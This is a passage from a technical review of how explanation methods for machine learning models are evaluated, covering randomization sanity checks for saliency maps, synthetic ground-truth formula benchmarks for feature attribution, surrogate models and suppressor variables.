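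They judged example maps by eye and did not repeat the random label test. Their argument also explains why two maps might highlight the same region better than it explains why they would match in fine detail, as the X-ray maps did. And anyone who uses Guided Backpropagation on ordinary photographs of single objects is still using it where it failed. The experiments do establish that the method is not insensitive to the model in every setting.

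The results of these tests also depend on the type of network. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, applied the tests to networks that locate objects. They scored the maps for 15 detections by eye, looking for signs such as outlines that survived randomization. On the detector EfficientDet-D0, Guided Backpropagation, integrated gradients and the SmoothGrad versions of both all got the same high score. On an older detector, Faster R-CNN, the two Guided Backpropagation methods scored much lower than the others. This was partly because EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs for Guided Backpropagation to modify, so the method works like the plain gradient there. On Faster R-CNN, the randomized maps also had a checkerboard pattern, which raised their SSIM and made them seem more similar to the originals than they were.

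Padmanabhan and colleagues ran the random label test on an object detector, using underwater images of litter. An object detector outputs a box and a class for each object, so they shuffled the classes and added noise to the boxes' coordinates. They found that the explanations' sensitivity to the labels and to the weights varied between object classes, and they recommend running the checks for each class.

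### Noise and the layers left intact

Many researchers later ranked methods by how far their maps changed, assuming that a bigger change meant a better method. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that such rankings conflicted with another common test. They took 1,000 ImageNet images, replaced the 30 regions that each method rated highest with blurred copies, and measured how quickly the network lost confidence in its answer. Guided Backpropagation did much better on this test than the plain gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, although it had done worse than all three in the weight test.

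One reason is that the similarity measures favour noise. If two patches are unrelated, their covariance is zero, and the second factor of the SSIM formula shrinks to *k*₂/(*v*<sub>*A*</sub> + *v*<sub>*B*</sub> + *k*₂), which is usually tiny. A program that ignored the network and returned fresh random numbers each time would therefore get an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, which helps the plain gradient in this test whether or not it is accurate. Binder and colleagues warn that tuning a method to do well on the test may make it noisier.

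The other reason is that randomizing from the top down leaves much of the network unchanged. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no set of weights above them can make the output depend on the grass, and a correct heatmap should leave it blank both before and after randomization. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay strong. For example, if two equally large groups of signals, one five times as strong as the other, feed into a unit with random weights, the weak group's contribution exceeds the strong group's in only about 6% of the cases where the strong group's is positive.

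Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized a layer in one such network, ResNet-34, its class scores remained clearly correlated with the original scores. The network was still doing much of what it had done before, so a faithful explanation should have stayed partly the same.

Binder and colleagues admit that the blurring test also has a weakness, because partly blurred images are unlike anything the network saw in training. The conflict between the two tests therefore does not prove that Guided Backpropagation is the better method. Binder and colleagues also agree that changing a model's weights should change its explanations. They conclude that the weight test can show whether randomization affects a method's maps, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass.

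### Two repairs

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix these problems with two new versions of the weight test. Smooth MPRT (for "model parameter randomisation test") makes 50 slightly noisy copies of each image and averages their heatmaps before comparing them, so that random variation cancels out. It also randomizes the layers from the bottom up. Efficient MPRT does not compare maps at all. It computes the complexity *ξ* of the heatmap *e* from the trained network and of the heatmap *ê* from a fully randomized one, and reports the relative increase:

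$$\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

The complexity of a map is the entropy of a histogram of its pixel scores, which is low when most scores fall into a few bins and high when they are spread evenly over many. Hedström and colleagues reason that a network with random weights has nothing orderly to explain, so a faithful map should become more complex. A method that does not use the weights gets zero.

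Smoothing made the gradient-based methods look worse and hardly affected Guided Backpropagation. The largest gap between methods narrowed only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 in SSIM on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so noise explains only a small part of the differences. Under Efficient MPRT, Guided Backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 order. All ten methods scored poorly in absolute terms, but all of them, including Guided Backpropagation, passed the simple yes-or-no test of whether their maps changed at all.

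Hedström and colleagues checked whether the new versions' scores held steady under small disturbances to the images or weights and changed under large ones. They combined the results into a reliability score from 0 to 1. Each new version beat the original test in 12 of 16 comparisons, but the margins were often small, and the highest score for any version was 0.74. Efficient MPRT also sometimes ranked random heatmaps above GradCAM or SmoothGrad, which makes it a poor basis for choosing between methods.

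### A changed map and a correct map

None of these versions specifies what either heatmap should look like. A method that reversed the sign of every gradient would present all the evidence for a class as evidence against it, yet it would pass just as the gradient does, because both maps would be reversed. Yona and Greenfeld could judge whether their maps were right only because they had built the tasks and knew which object determined the label.

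A network trained on random labels may still rely on the parts of the image that mattered for the original task, so its heatmaps may be right to highlight them. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) says they should not, but the test does not require this. In MNIST, nearly everything that distinguishes one image from another lies in or near the strokes of the digit, so a network that has memorised the images must rely on that area too. Correct heatmaps could then cover the digit for both networks and differ only in their details and signs. This also makes the result for Guided Backpropagation harder to interpret, since positive scores across a digit are not wrong in themselves.

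### How researchers classify and use the tests now

Recent reviews treat the tests as a minimum requirement. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call both necessary but not sufficient, and their ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attribution includes reporting at least one. Reviewers disagree about what the weight test measures. Dembinsky and colleagues place it under fidelity, which covers how accurately an explanation reflects the model. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI in Remote Sensing* (2025) puts randomization in its own category and uses Efficient MPRT. A separate category seems safer, since random noise can do well on the original test without reflecting the model at all.

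Researchers who propose new methods have become more cautious about the weight test. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites Binder and colleagues' criticisms and runs it only as a "complementary diagnostic tool". Others still use the test to draw conclusions about individual methods. *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of networks that detect crop diseases, ran a cascading version on 40 images from four apple classes and measured each method's rank correlation with its original maps. GradCAM's correlation dropped to 0.39 once the top layer was randomized, and eventually to between 0.15 and 0.18. SmoothGrad's was still 0.81 after two stages and fell to between 0.20 and 0.32 only when earlier layers were randomized.

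The study concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails, and that readers should remember this when they see how often its maps point to the diseased spots. That caution is reasonable, but by Binder and colleagues' argument, some of the similarity between SmoothGrad's maps may have been correct. The maps stayed similar while most of the lower layers were intact, and those layers still determined which parts of the image could affect the output.

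## Can a tool recover a formula that the tester wrote?

The easiest test of this kind uses two inputs and a formula that depends on only one of them. *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data* (2020) uses the formula *y* = *x*₁. A logistic regression trained on 700 rows had weights of 11.98 on *x*₁ and 0.04 on *x*₂, and the SHAP scores for *x*₁ were about a hundred times as large as those for *x*₂. A tool could hardly fail this test, because only one input affects the output and its effect is linear, but formulas in which inputs act together are harder.

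### The right answer for one formula

Hall and colleagues used a formula that sets the label to 1 when the score *num1*·*num4* + |*num8*|·*num9*² is at least 0.42. The score contains two interactions, meaning that the effect of one input depends on the value of another. To work out how much importance each input deserves, we assume that the inputs are independent and that each follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and we ignore the noise and the threshold.

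The variance of *num1*·*num4* is then 1, and that of |*num8*|·*num9*² is 3 − 2/π, or 2.36, for a total of 3.36. Each input to the second term accounts for part of that term's variance on its own. For a given *num8*, the average of |*num8*|·*num9*² is |*num8*|, because *num9*² averages 1, and the variance of |*num8*| is 1 − 2/π, or 0.36. For a given *num9*, the average is √(2/π)·*num9*², which has a variance of 4/π, or 1.27. The remaining 0.73 arises only when both inputs vary, and the Shapley rule splits it equally between them.

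| Input | Variance from the input alone | Half of the joint variance | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *num1* | 0 | 0.50 | 15% |
| *num4* | 0 | 0.50 | 15% |
| *num8* | 0.36 | 0.36 | 22% |
| *num9* | 1.27 | 0.36 | 49% |

The zeros matter for anyone who studies one input at a time. Whatever the value of *num1*, *num4* is as likely to be positive as negative, so their product averages zero. A plot of the average score against *num1* is therefore a flat line, even though *num1* accounts for 15% of the variance. The labels do depend weakly on *num1* because of the threshold. Before any noise, the chance of a label of 1 is about 39% when *num1* is 0 and 53% when it is 1 or −1, because values further from zero spread the scores out and put more of them above 0.42. But the pattern is the same on both sides of zero, so the correlation between *num1* and the label is still zero.

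Shapley values for single rows do detect *num1*. If *num1* is 2 and *num4* is 0.5, their product is 1 and each input gets a score of 0.5. If *num4* is −0.5 instead, each gets −0.5. These scores don't cancel in global SHAP importance, which ignores signs. Under the same assumptions, it gives *num1* and *num4* 17% of the total each, *num8* 26% and *num9* 41%. The order is the same as in the table but the proportions are not, so checking proportions requires calculating the answer for the measure the tool uses. *num1* and *num4* are tied on both measures, so a tool may rank either higher.

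### What agreement between tools proves

In the 2018 version of the test, described in the O'Reilly article, XGBoost's own importance score, treeinterpreter and SHAP all ranked the four inputs in the formula higher than the noise inputs. They did not rank the four in exactly the same order, as expected given the tie and the different ways they measure importance.

The local explanations matched the formula less closely. For the row with the median prediction, LIME, treeinterpreter and SHAP all gave weight to *num2*, which is not in the formula. The O'Reilly article takes this agreement as a sign that the model itself relied on *num2*. The model had apparently learned a chance pattern, despite a validation set and complexity penalties meant to prevent this.

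The tools' agreement is stronger evidence if their mistakes are independent. Suppose each tool wrongly flags a given noise column 10% of the time. All three will flag it 0.1% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 10% of the time if the mistakes all come from one shared flaw. Treeinterpreter and SHAP are closely related, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent tools. LIME's result adds more because LIME uses only the model's outputs, not the trees inside it.

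The inference about the model is therefore plausible, but a tester can check it directly by changing *num2* in that row and running the model again to see whether the prediction changes. Training a new model on fresh data from the same formula would show whether the dependence was a fluke of the original sample. Agreement among the three tools can't show this, because they all explained the same model. The charts for the whole dataset did not reveal the problem.

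Apparent disagreement between tools can also mislead. LIME gave all the important inputs negative scores, while the other two tools gave both positive and negative scores. This was probably because LIME's baseline for this row was 0.7, well above the model's prediction of 0.3.

### Plots that reveal an interaction

An importance score can show that *num8* and *num9* matter without showing that they interact. To check whether a model had learned the interactions, Hall and colleagues combined two kinds of plot with a simpler model.

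A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes with one input. To draw it for *num9*, the software sets *num9* to the same value in every row, averages the model's predictions, and repeats this for a range of values. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot skips the averaging and draws a separate curve for each row. If *num9* had the same effect in every row, all the curves would be parallel to the average curve. Where they aren't parallel, the effect of *num9* depends on other inputs.

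We can work out from the formula where this should happen. When *num9* is 0, the second term is 0 and the label depends only on *num1*·*num4*. A row in which *num1*·*num4* is 1 has label 1 whatever *num9* is, so its curve should be flat. A row in which *num1*·*num4* is −1 and *num8* is 1 has label 1 only when *num9* is above about 1.2 or below about −1.2. When *num9* is far from 0, nearly every row has label 1, so the curves should come together again. With standard normal inputs, 23% of rows have label 1 when *num9* is 0 and about 88% when it is 2 or −2.

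In Hall and colleagues' plots, the ICE curves diverged from the partial dependence curve when *num9* was between about −1 and 1. They then trained a surrogate model, a single small decision tree that imitates the large model's predictions. Within the same range of *num9*, the tree split on one input after another along the same branch, matching the interactions in the formula.

The two methods compensate for each other's weaknesses. The curves come from the large model itself but do not identify the other inputs involved. The tree identifies them, but it only approximates the model, and trees of this kind have trouble with a product such as *num1*·*num4*. They are built one split at a time, and splitting the rows at *num1* = 0 does not help by itself, because both halves contain the same share of 1s. *num4* becomes useful only after that split.

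### Friedman's function

Many testers use a formula by the statistician Jerome Friedman:

$$y=10\sin(\pi x_1x_2)+20(x_3-0.5)^2+10x_4+5x_5$$

The function combines an interaction, a curved term and two linear terms, and testers usually add columns that don't affect the result. In 2020 Hall, Gill, Schmidt and Kim Montgomery trained an explainable neural network on data from a version of this function with added noise and extra columns, including two for testing fairness tools. Such a network forms weighted sums of the inputs, passes each sum through a small subnetwork that learns a curve, then adds up the curves. A person can read the weights and plot the curves to see how the model works, without a separate explanation tool.

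The network recovered much of the formula. One subnetwork responded mainly to *x*₃ and had learned a roughly quadratic curve. Another had a complicated mixture of inputs but weighted *x*₄ and *x*₅ in the correct ratio of 2 to 1. The interaction was harder to recover. Three subnetworks together approximated the sine of *x*₁*x*₂, because a network that can only apply curves to weighted sums of its inputs cannot multiply two inputs directly. Someone reading the plots would see that *x*₁ and *x*₂ matter but would have trouble guessing the formula.

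The correct ratio between the scores for *x*₄ and *x*₅ also depends on the tool. If the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average size of the SHAP scores should be twice as large for *x*₄ as for *x*₅. A tool that divides up the variance should give *x*₄ four times as much as *x*₅, because variance depends on the square of the coefficient.

### Two thousand formulas without a trained model

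A single formula may happen to suit a particular tool. In *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2021) used a program to generate 2,000 formulas with varying numbers of inputs, interactions and unused columns. They ran the explanation tools directly on the formulas, without training a model, so a wrong explanation could not result from a model failing to learn the formula.

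Each formula was a sum of pieces, and each piece could combine several inputs. In Hall's formula, the pieces would be *num1*·*num4* and |*num8*|·*num9*². Since there is no single correct way to divide a piece among its inputs, Carmichael and Scheirer compared totals. For example, the scores for *num1* and *num4* should add up to *num1*·*num4*. This comparison cannot detect when a tool assigns the whole product to *num1* and nothing to *num4*. Carmichael and Scheirer also converted the scores of different tools to a common scale, which avoids the confusion over LIME's baseline.

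SHAP came closest to the correct contributions, but every tool's errors grew as the formulas gained inputs and interactions. Many runs also failed because the tool tried values for which the formula was undefined, or ran out of time or memory. SHAP explained 91% of the formulas and LIME only 39%. The large formulas that LIME did explain were simple ones, which made it seem to improve as the number of inputs increased. A ranking that leaves out failed runs would therefore make LIME look better than it is.

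The inputs in these formulas were all independent. This suits SHAP, because its general-purpose version treats inputs as independent when it calculates scores. In real data, inputs such as income and debt are usually correlated.

### Exact Shapley values and correlated inputs

*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) introduces XAI-Bench, a test suite that lets the tester set the correlation between inputs. It also supplies correct Shapley values to compare with a tool's scores.

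A Shapley value requires *f*(*S*), the model's output when only the inputs in *S* are available. One definition is the average output over all rows with the same values for those inputs. Real data may contain few such rows or none, and the calculation needs an average for every subset of the inputs, which means 32 averages for five inputs and 2,048 for eleven. In simulated data, the tester knows the distribution and can draw as many values as each average requires. For example, if two standard normal inputs have correlation *r* and the second equals *v*, then the first is normal with mean *rv* and variance 1 − *r*². The number of subsets still doubles with each extra input, so the method is practical only for tables with few inputs.

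Correlation between inputs can change the answer, even for a model that simply outputs *x*₁. Suppose *x*₁ and *x*₂ have a correlation of 0.5, and both equal 1 in a given row. The expected output is 0 if neither input is known, 0.5 if only *x*₂ is known, and 1 if *x*₁ is known. Averaging over the two orders of revealing the inputs gives *x*₁ a Shapley value of 0.75 and *x*₂ a value of 0.25, although the model never uses *x*₂. If the calculation treats the inputs as independent, the values are 1 and 0. XAI-Bench offers both versions.

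Liu and colleagues trained a neural network on data in which every pair of inputs had a correlation of 0.5 and the label was a sum of curves, one for each input. They compared several tools, including SHAPR, a version of SHAP that accounts for correlations; MAPLE, which fits a linear formula to rows that a forest treats as similar; and breakDown, which adds inputs one by one, starting with the most influential. The table gives some of their results, with random scores for comparison.

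| Tool | Correlation with correct Shapley values | Faithfulness | Monotonicity | Infidelity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPR | 0.930 | 0.799 | 0.550 | 0.036 |
| SHAP | 0.810 | 0.651 | 0.537 | 0.050 |
| LIME | 0.711 | 0.524 | 0.517 | 0.053 |
| MAPLE | 0.530 | 0.478 | 0.543 | 0.019 |
| breakDown | −0.127 | 0.110 | 0.562 | 0.126 |
| Random scores | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.525 | 0.114 |

Faithfulness is the correlation between the score a tool gives each input and the change in output when that input is replaced by values that are likely given the other inputs. Monotonicity measures how regularly the output responds as inputs are added in order of importance. Infidelity measures how poorly the scores predict the effect of small random changes to the inputs.

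Which tool does best depends on the measure. BreakDown did best on monotonicity and worst on Shapley values. Monotonicity is the least informative column, since random scores get 0.525 and the best tool gets only 0.562. SHAPR leads the first column partly because it is designed to estimate the same quantity that the answer key contains.

A different answer key reverses the order of the two SHAP versions. When Carmichael and Scheirer moved from generated formulas to models trained on real house prices, their answer key counted only what each piece of the model contributed, regardless of correlations between inputs. SHAP's average error was 0.001, and SHAPR's was 0.111 for one model and 0.209 for another, on a scale where 0 is perfect. This surprised them, but the example above suggests a reason. SHAPR may give credit to an unused input that is correlated with a used one, and their answer key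 counts that as a mistake.

Liu and colleagues also varied the correlation between inputs. On data from a linear formula, most tools had a faithfulness above 0.9 when the inputs were independent. Faithfulness generally fell as the correlation rose, and LIME lost as much as 90% of its score at a correlation of 0.99. Part of that drop may come from the measure rather than from LIME. When two inputs are that closely correlated, knowing one leaves the other with only 14% of its original spread, so replacing it barely changes the output. The measure then depends on these small changes, and even a tool that correctly reports the model's weights can score badly.

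The suite also has a gap, because only one of its four kinds of formula contains an interaction. In that kind, the weights change when the sum of the inputs turns negative. In the other three, each input contributes separately to the label, so a tool could do well on them and still miss the interaction *num1*·*num4*.

To make the data more realistic, Liu and colleagues generated artificial wines whose eleven measurements had the same correlations as in a real wine dataset, and rated each one's quality based on the most similar real wines. For a decision tree trained on these data, SHAPR's scores had a correlation of 0.945 with the correct Shapley values, compared with 0.825 for SHAP and 0.745 for LIME. This order resembles the one in the table, which is some evidence that the earlier result was not specific to one formula.

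### Credit data without a formula

In *Accuracy of Explanations of Machine Learning Models for Credit Decisions*, a working paper from Spain's central bank, Alonso and Carbó (2022) built their data in the opposite direction, starting with the labels. They set 3% to 7% of borrowers to default, then drew each input from one distribution for defaulters and another for everyone else. The less the two distributions overlapped, the better the input predicted default. They then degraded each input by adding random error to some of its values, moving others to the wrong rows and deleting others. They produced 250 datasets, with 71 inputs on average.

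Alonso and Carbó had no generating function to check against, so they used a ranking of the inputs as the known answer. They added up four numbers for each input (the overlap and the shares of noisy, misplaced and missing values) and ranked the inputs with the lowest totals as the most important. They trained XGBoost and a neural network on each dataset and compared this ranking with those from SHAP and permutation importance.

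To compare two rankings they used rank-biased overlap. If *A*<sub>*d*</sub> is the share of inputs that the two top-*d* lists have in common, the measure is

$$(1-q)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty}q^{\,d-1}A_d$$

A smaller *q* puts more weight on the top of the list. The top ten places have 27% of the weight at *q* = 0.99 and 78% at *q* = 0.925. The last column of the table compares sizes instead of ranks, with the sign reversed so that higher is better.

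| Model and tool | Whole ranking (*q* = 0.99) | Top of ranking (*q* = 0.925) | Correlation of sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, SHAP | 0.897 | 0.663 | 0.80 |
| XGBoost, permutation importance | 0.861 | 0.564 | 0.62 |
| Neural network, SHAP | 0.840 | 0.558 | 0.58 |
| Neural network, permutation importance | 0.836 | 0.555 | 0.53 |

The high scores for the whole ranking are less impressive than they look, because guessing would also score well. The standard version of the measure counts the lists as agreeing fully once every input is on both, so a random ordering of 71 inputs would average about 0.72 at *q* = 0.99, but only 0.19 at *q* = 0.925. The middle column is the better guide, and it shows that both tools found real signal but made many mistakes near the top. In one dataset, SHAP put the most important input first but ranked the next two 10th and 15th.

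SHAP's advantage over permutation importance was clear for XGBoost. For the neural network, the difference in overlap was too small to rule out chance.

Some of the mismatches may come from the answer key, because adding the four numbers wrongly treats them as interchangeable. An input whose distributions hardly overlap becomes almost useless if 95% of its values are in the wrong rows. Its total can still equal that of an input with a weak signal and fewer misplaced values, so a tool that ranked the two differently could be right.

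Both tools also matched the planted ranking more closely when the model predicted better. On 20 of the datasets, Alonso and Carbó trained five weaker versions of XGBoost. A 1% higher AUC was associated with a rise of about 0.68% in SHAP's overlap with the planted ranking and 0.64% in permutation importance's. Alonso and Carbó acknowledge that the correlations between their inputs stayed between −10% and 10%, much weaker than is typical in real credit data. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well either tool would work on a lender's actual data.

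### Simple models that imitate a complex one

Many other methods are similar to Hall's surrogate tree. Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Random Forests*, compared twelve methods that turn a random forest into something simpler, such as one tree, a linear formula or a short list of rules. They generated 100 datasets from each of eleven formulas. For all but one of the methods, they recorded the share of the formula's inputs that the method used and the share of the noise inputs that it used.

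In one design, eight inputs affected the outcome through exponential terms, interactions and a sine, and the other 92 had no effect. The table gives median results for five methods.

| Method | What it produces | Real inputs used | Noise inputs used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node harvest | Weighted average over overlapping groups of rows | 87.5% | 0% |
| SIRUS | Rules that recur across many trees | 75% | 0% |
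| RuleFit | Rules combined with linear terms | 62.5% | 0% |
| Linear model | A weighted sum of inputs | 100% | 23.9% |
| Most representative tree | The forest's most typical tree | 100% | 100% |

Model size partly explains why some methods used more noise inputs than others. Mairhöfer and colleagues limited RuleFit to nine conditions or linear terms and SIRUS to ten rules, so neither could include many noise inputs. The most representative tree is an existing tree that they could not shorten, and it typically had 671 splits. But node harvest avoided the noise inputs even though its models were also large.

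Another design was an extreme case of the difficulty with *num1*·*num4*. Each row had 20 yes/no inputs, and the label was 1 when exactly one of the first two was "yes". Neither of those two inputs helps predict the label without the other, and there were only 100 training rows. Two methods, inTrees (which extracts rules from the forest) and ART (which builds a new tree to resemble those in the forest), found both inputs and used none of the other 18.

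RuleFit's predictions were the closest to the forest's in that design, but the inputs it used did not match the forest's well. A surrogate trained only on the forest's predictions has no access to how the forest computed them. Carmichael and Scheirer had found something similar for attribution tools. Across seven models trained on real data, the rank correlation between how well a tool reproduced a model's output and how correct its explanation was ranged from 0.2 to 1. Close agreement with a model's predictions is therefore weak evidence that a surrogate tree shows how the model works, and Hall and colleagues sensibly checked theirs against curves drawn from the model itself.

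The test of correlated inputs was milder than in XAI-Bench. In one design, five of the ten real inputs each belonged to a group of five inputs with pairwise correlations of 0.3. Across this and four related designs, inTrees and node harvest had the best balance, finding comparatively many real inputs without using noise.

The most representative tree has the worst result in the table, with a false alarm for every noise input when it is judged against the formula. But it is one of the forest's own trees, so the forest did split on the noise inputs it contains. It was often the most accurate method for showing which inputs the forest's trees used.

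## Should an explanation match the data or the model?

The most representative tree did badly when judged against the formula and well when judged against the forest. The same conflict can arise with a perfect model and a tool that makes no mistakes. Suppose the label *y* is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and *d* is random noise, independent of *y*, with mean 0 and standard deviation 3. A model gets two inputs:

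$$x_1=y+d,\qquad x_2=d$$

With *x*₁ alone, a model can predict the label correctly only 63% of the time, because the noise is much larger than the signal. With *x*₂ alone, it can do no better than chance. With both, it can subtract one from the other and recover *y* exactly. *x*₂ is a suppressor variable, an input unrelated to the label that still improves prediction by cancelling noise in another input.

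*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) gives a medical example. Suppose the normal level of a disease marker differs between men and women, but the disease is equally common in both. A patient's sex alone then does not help predict whether they are ill, but a model that subtracts the normal level for that sex from the patient's measured level will diagnose the disease more accurately.

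The table shows the scores several methods give the two inputs when the model is *x*₁ − *x*₂ and the noise is normally distributed. The gradient and SHAP scores are for a row where *y* is 1 and *d* is 3, so *x*₁ is 4 and *x*₂ is 3.

| Method | Score for *x*₁ | Score for *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| SHAP, treating the inputs as independent | 4 | −3 |
| SHAP, accounting for the correlation | 0.71 | 0.29 |
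| Permutation importance (rise in mean squared error) | 20 | 18 |
| Covariance with the model's output | 1 | 0 |

When SHAP treats the inputs as independent, an input's score in a linear model is its weight times its distance from its average (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020, *True to the Model or True to the Data?*). This gives 4 for *x*₁ and −3 for *x*₂. In the version that accounts for correlation, the expected output stays at 0 when only *x*₂ is known, rises to 0.42 when only *x*₁ is known, and rises to 1 when both are known. *x*₂ therefore adds nothing when it comes first and 0.58 when it comes second, so its score is the average, 0.29.

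Only the last method gives *x*₂ a score of zero. Haufe and colleagues proposed it in 2014 as a better guide to a linear model than the model's weights. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out the general case, in which the noise in the two inputs has standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂ and correlation *c*. The best classifier then gives the inputs the weights

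$$w_1=\alpha,\qquad w_2=-\alpha\,\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}$$

where *α* is a scaling constant. The gradient for *x*₂ is therefore zero only if the two noises are uncorrelated. Deleting *x*₂ from the model raises the squared error by *α*²*c*²*s*₁², and shuffling it raises the error by twice as much. The partial dependence plot for *x*₂ is a sloping line, which a reader could easily mistake for a relationship between *x*₂ and the label. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) calls methods that behave this way "suppressor attributors".

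### Is the score for *x*₂ a mistake?

Wilming and colleagues say that an input can be important only if it has a statistical association with the label. By that definition, any score for *x*₂ other than zero is a false positive. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the same example and objects that the weights make the two inputs look equally important, although one carries only noise. In practice, a doctor who sees a high score for sex may wrongly conclude that the disease is more common in one sex, or may lose trust in a model that works perfectly.

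The opposing view is that an explanation should be "true to the model", in Chen and colleagues' phrase. One rule for such explanations, the dummy axiom, gives a score of zero only to inputs that can never change the output. Changing *x*₂ while *x*₁ stays fixed always changes the output, so *x*₂ cannot score zero under this rule. A score of zero would also hide a weakness in the model. If the sensor that measures *x*₂ broke and always returned 0, the model's accuracy would fall from 100% to 63%.

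Chen and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on the purpose, and they compared the two versions of SHAP on two tasks. In the first, they trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict which borrowers would default. They then ranked each applicant's inputs by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their averages. The predicted risk fell much faster with the version that treats inputs as independent. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model that version's score is exactly the change from setting an input to its average. Still, a rejected applicant would want to know about that change.

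The second task used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients. Chen and colleagues simulated each patient's response to a drug by adding up the measurements for 40 randomly chosen genes and some noise. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to use only one input from a correlated group. On this task, the version of SHAP that accounts for correlation found more of the 40 genes, because it also assigned importance to genes that the lasso had left out in favour of correlated ones.

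Even that version gives *x*₂ a score of 0.29, so an explanation that Chen and colleagues call "true to the data" would not satisfy Wilming and colleagues. The lasso left out genes that carried information about the drug response. A suppressor is the reverse case, an input that carries no information of its own but that the model still uses.

The data also cannot show whether *x*₂ matters, because two different procedures produce rows with exactly the same distribution. A tester could draw *y* and *d* first and add them to get *x*₁, as above. Or the tester could draw *x*₂ at random, add or subtract 1 to get *x*₁, and then compute the label as *y* = *x*₁ − *x*₂. In the second procedure, *x*₂ is part of the generating function, so a tool that gave it zero would fail the kind of formula test that Hall and colleagues ran.

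Both situations occur in practice. In the first, a patient's sex corrects a measurement but has no effect on the disease. In the second, a shop's costs help determine its profit. If bigger shops have higher revenue and higher costs but no higher profit, costs alone do not help predict profit, but of two shops with the same revenue, the one with higher costs earns less. Someone who has only the data table cannot tell which situation they are in.

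### Suppressors in images

To see how much suppressors affect explanations of neural networks, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, generated sets of 40,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels. The networks had to classify them by shapes made of four blocks, like the pieces in the game Tetris. There were four tasks:

- In the linear task, an image has either a T near the top left corner or an L near the bottom right, added to the background.
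- In the multiplicative task, the shapes are in the same places, but the background is multiplied by them.
- In the third task, the T or L can be anywhere in the image and can be rotated.
- In the XOR task, every image contains both shapes, each either brighter or darker than the background. The class depends on whether the two match.

Each task had three backgrounds: plain random noise, noise blurred so that neighbouring pixels resemble one another, and greyscale photographs. The blurred noise creates suppressors. A pixel just outside the T has nearly the same noise as a pixel just inside it, so a network can detect the T more easily by subtracting one from the other.

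Clark and colleagues trained a linear model (on the linear task only), a fully connected network and a convolutional network. They applied sixteen explanation methods to images that the models had classified correctly. For comparison, they scored four "explanations" that ignore the model: two edge detectors, random numbers and the image itself. They used two measures. If the answer key contains n pixels, the first measure counts how many of the n highest-scoring pixels are in the key. The second, the earth mover's distance, measures how far the scores would have to move across the image to match the key.

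Most methods did worse on blurred noise than on plain noise, as Clark and colleagues had predicted. With blurred noise, an edge detector called the Laplace filter beat nearly all of them on the XOR task and the moving-shapes task. In the version published in *Machine Learning* in 2024, Clark and colleagues conclude that popular methods often cannot significantly outperform random scores and edge detection. Explanations also differed greatly between types of network and highlighted different irrelevant pixels, even though all the networks solved the task.

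The edge detector's task was easy because a shape with fairly sharp edges stands out against a blurred background. The detector would also fail the random label test from 2018, because its output is the same for every network. A high score in XAI-TRIS therefore shows that a map highlights the right place, but not that it reveals anything about the network. If a network does subtract the noise around the T, a map that highlights the surrounding pixels describes the network correctly but still loses points.

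The XOR task also exposes a problem with the definition of importance. A pixel in the T is equally likely to be bright in either class, so no single pixel is associated with the label. Clark and colleagues sensibly still count the pixels of both shapes as important, and their rule allows this because it also accepts inputs related to the label "by construction". But a suppressor also helps prediction only in combination with other inputs. The two cases differ in how the tester produced the label, which users of real data seldom know.

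### When a network ignores the planted signal

A network can also use less information than the tester planted. In the linear task, an empty corner is as informative as an occupied one, so Clark and colleagues count both corners as correct in every image. A network could solve the task using only one corner, and an accurate map would then cover only half of the answer key. They acknowledge that a network may use only some of the important pixels, and they chose measures that penalize omissions less than false positives.

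Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, show that this happens in practice. They planted relevant objects in the centre and at the edge of each image and trained a network until it classified 100% of the training images correctly. The network relied only on the objects at the edge. Scoring a tool against all the planted objects would have penalised it for missing the central ones, even though the network ignored them.

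Testers still infer from high accuracy that a network uses what they planted. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* does this for its *Where's Waldo?* images, which its networks classified with about 99% accuracy. That is good evidence that they used the planted shapes, but a network might recognise a square by its corners alone, as Zhang and colleagues point out about such designs. The suppressor example also shows that highlighting the background is not always a mistake, although the CAM paper calls it "definitely an error". A network might use the surrounding scene to judge how strongly a shape stands out.

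### Checking what a trained network uses

One solution is to train the network as usual and then check what it relies on. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) did this in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, using small black images that could contain a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. There are twelve combinations, counting images with no letter. They chose a rule for labelling the combinations, trained a convolutional network on the labelled images and tested it on new images of every combination. Some combinations differ by only one object, so they could confirm which objects changed the prediction.

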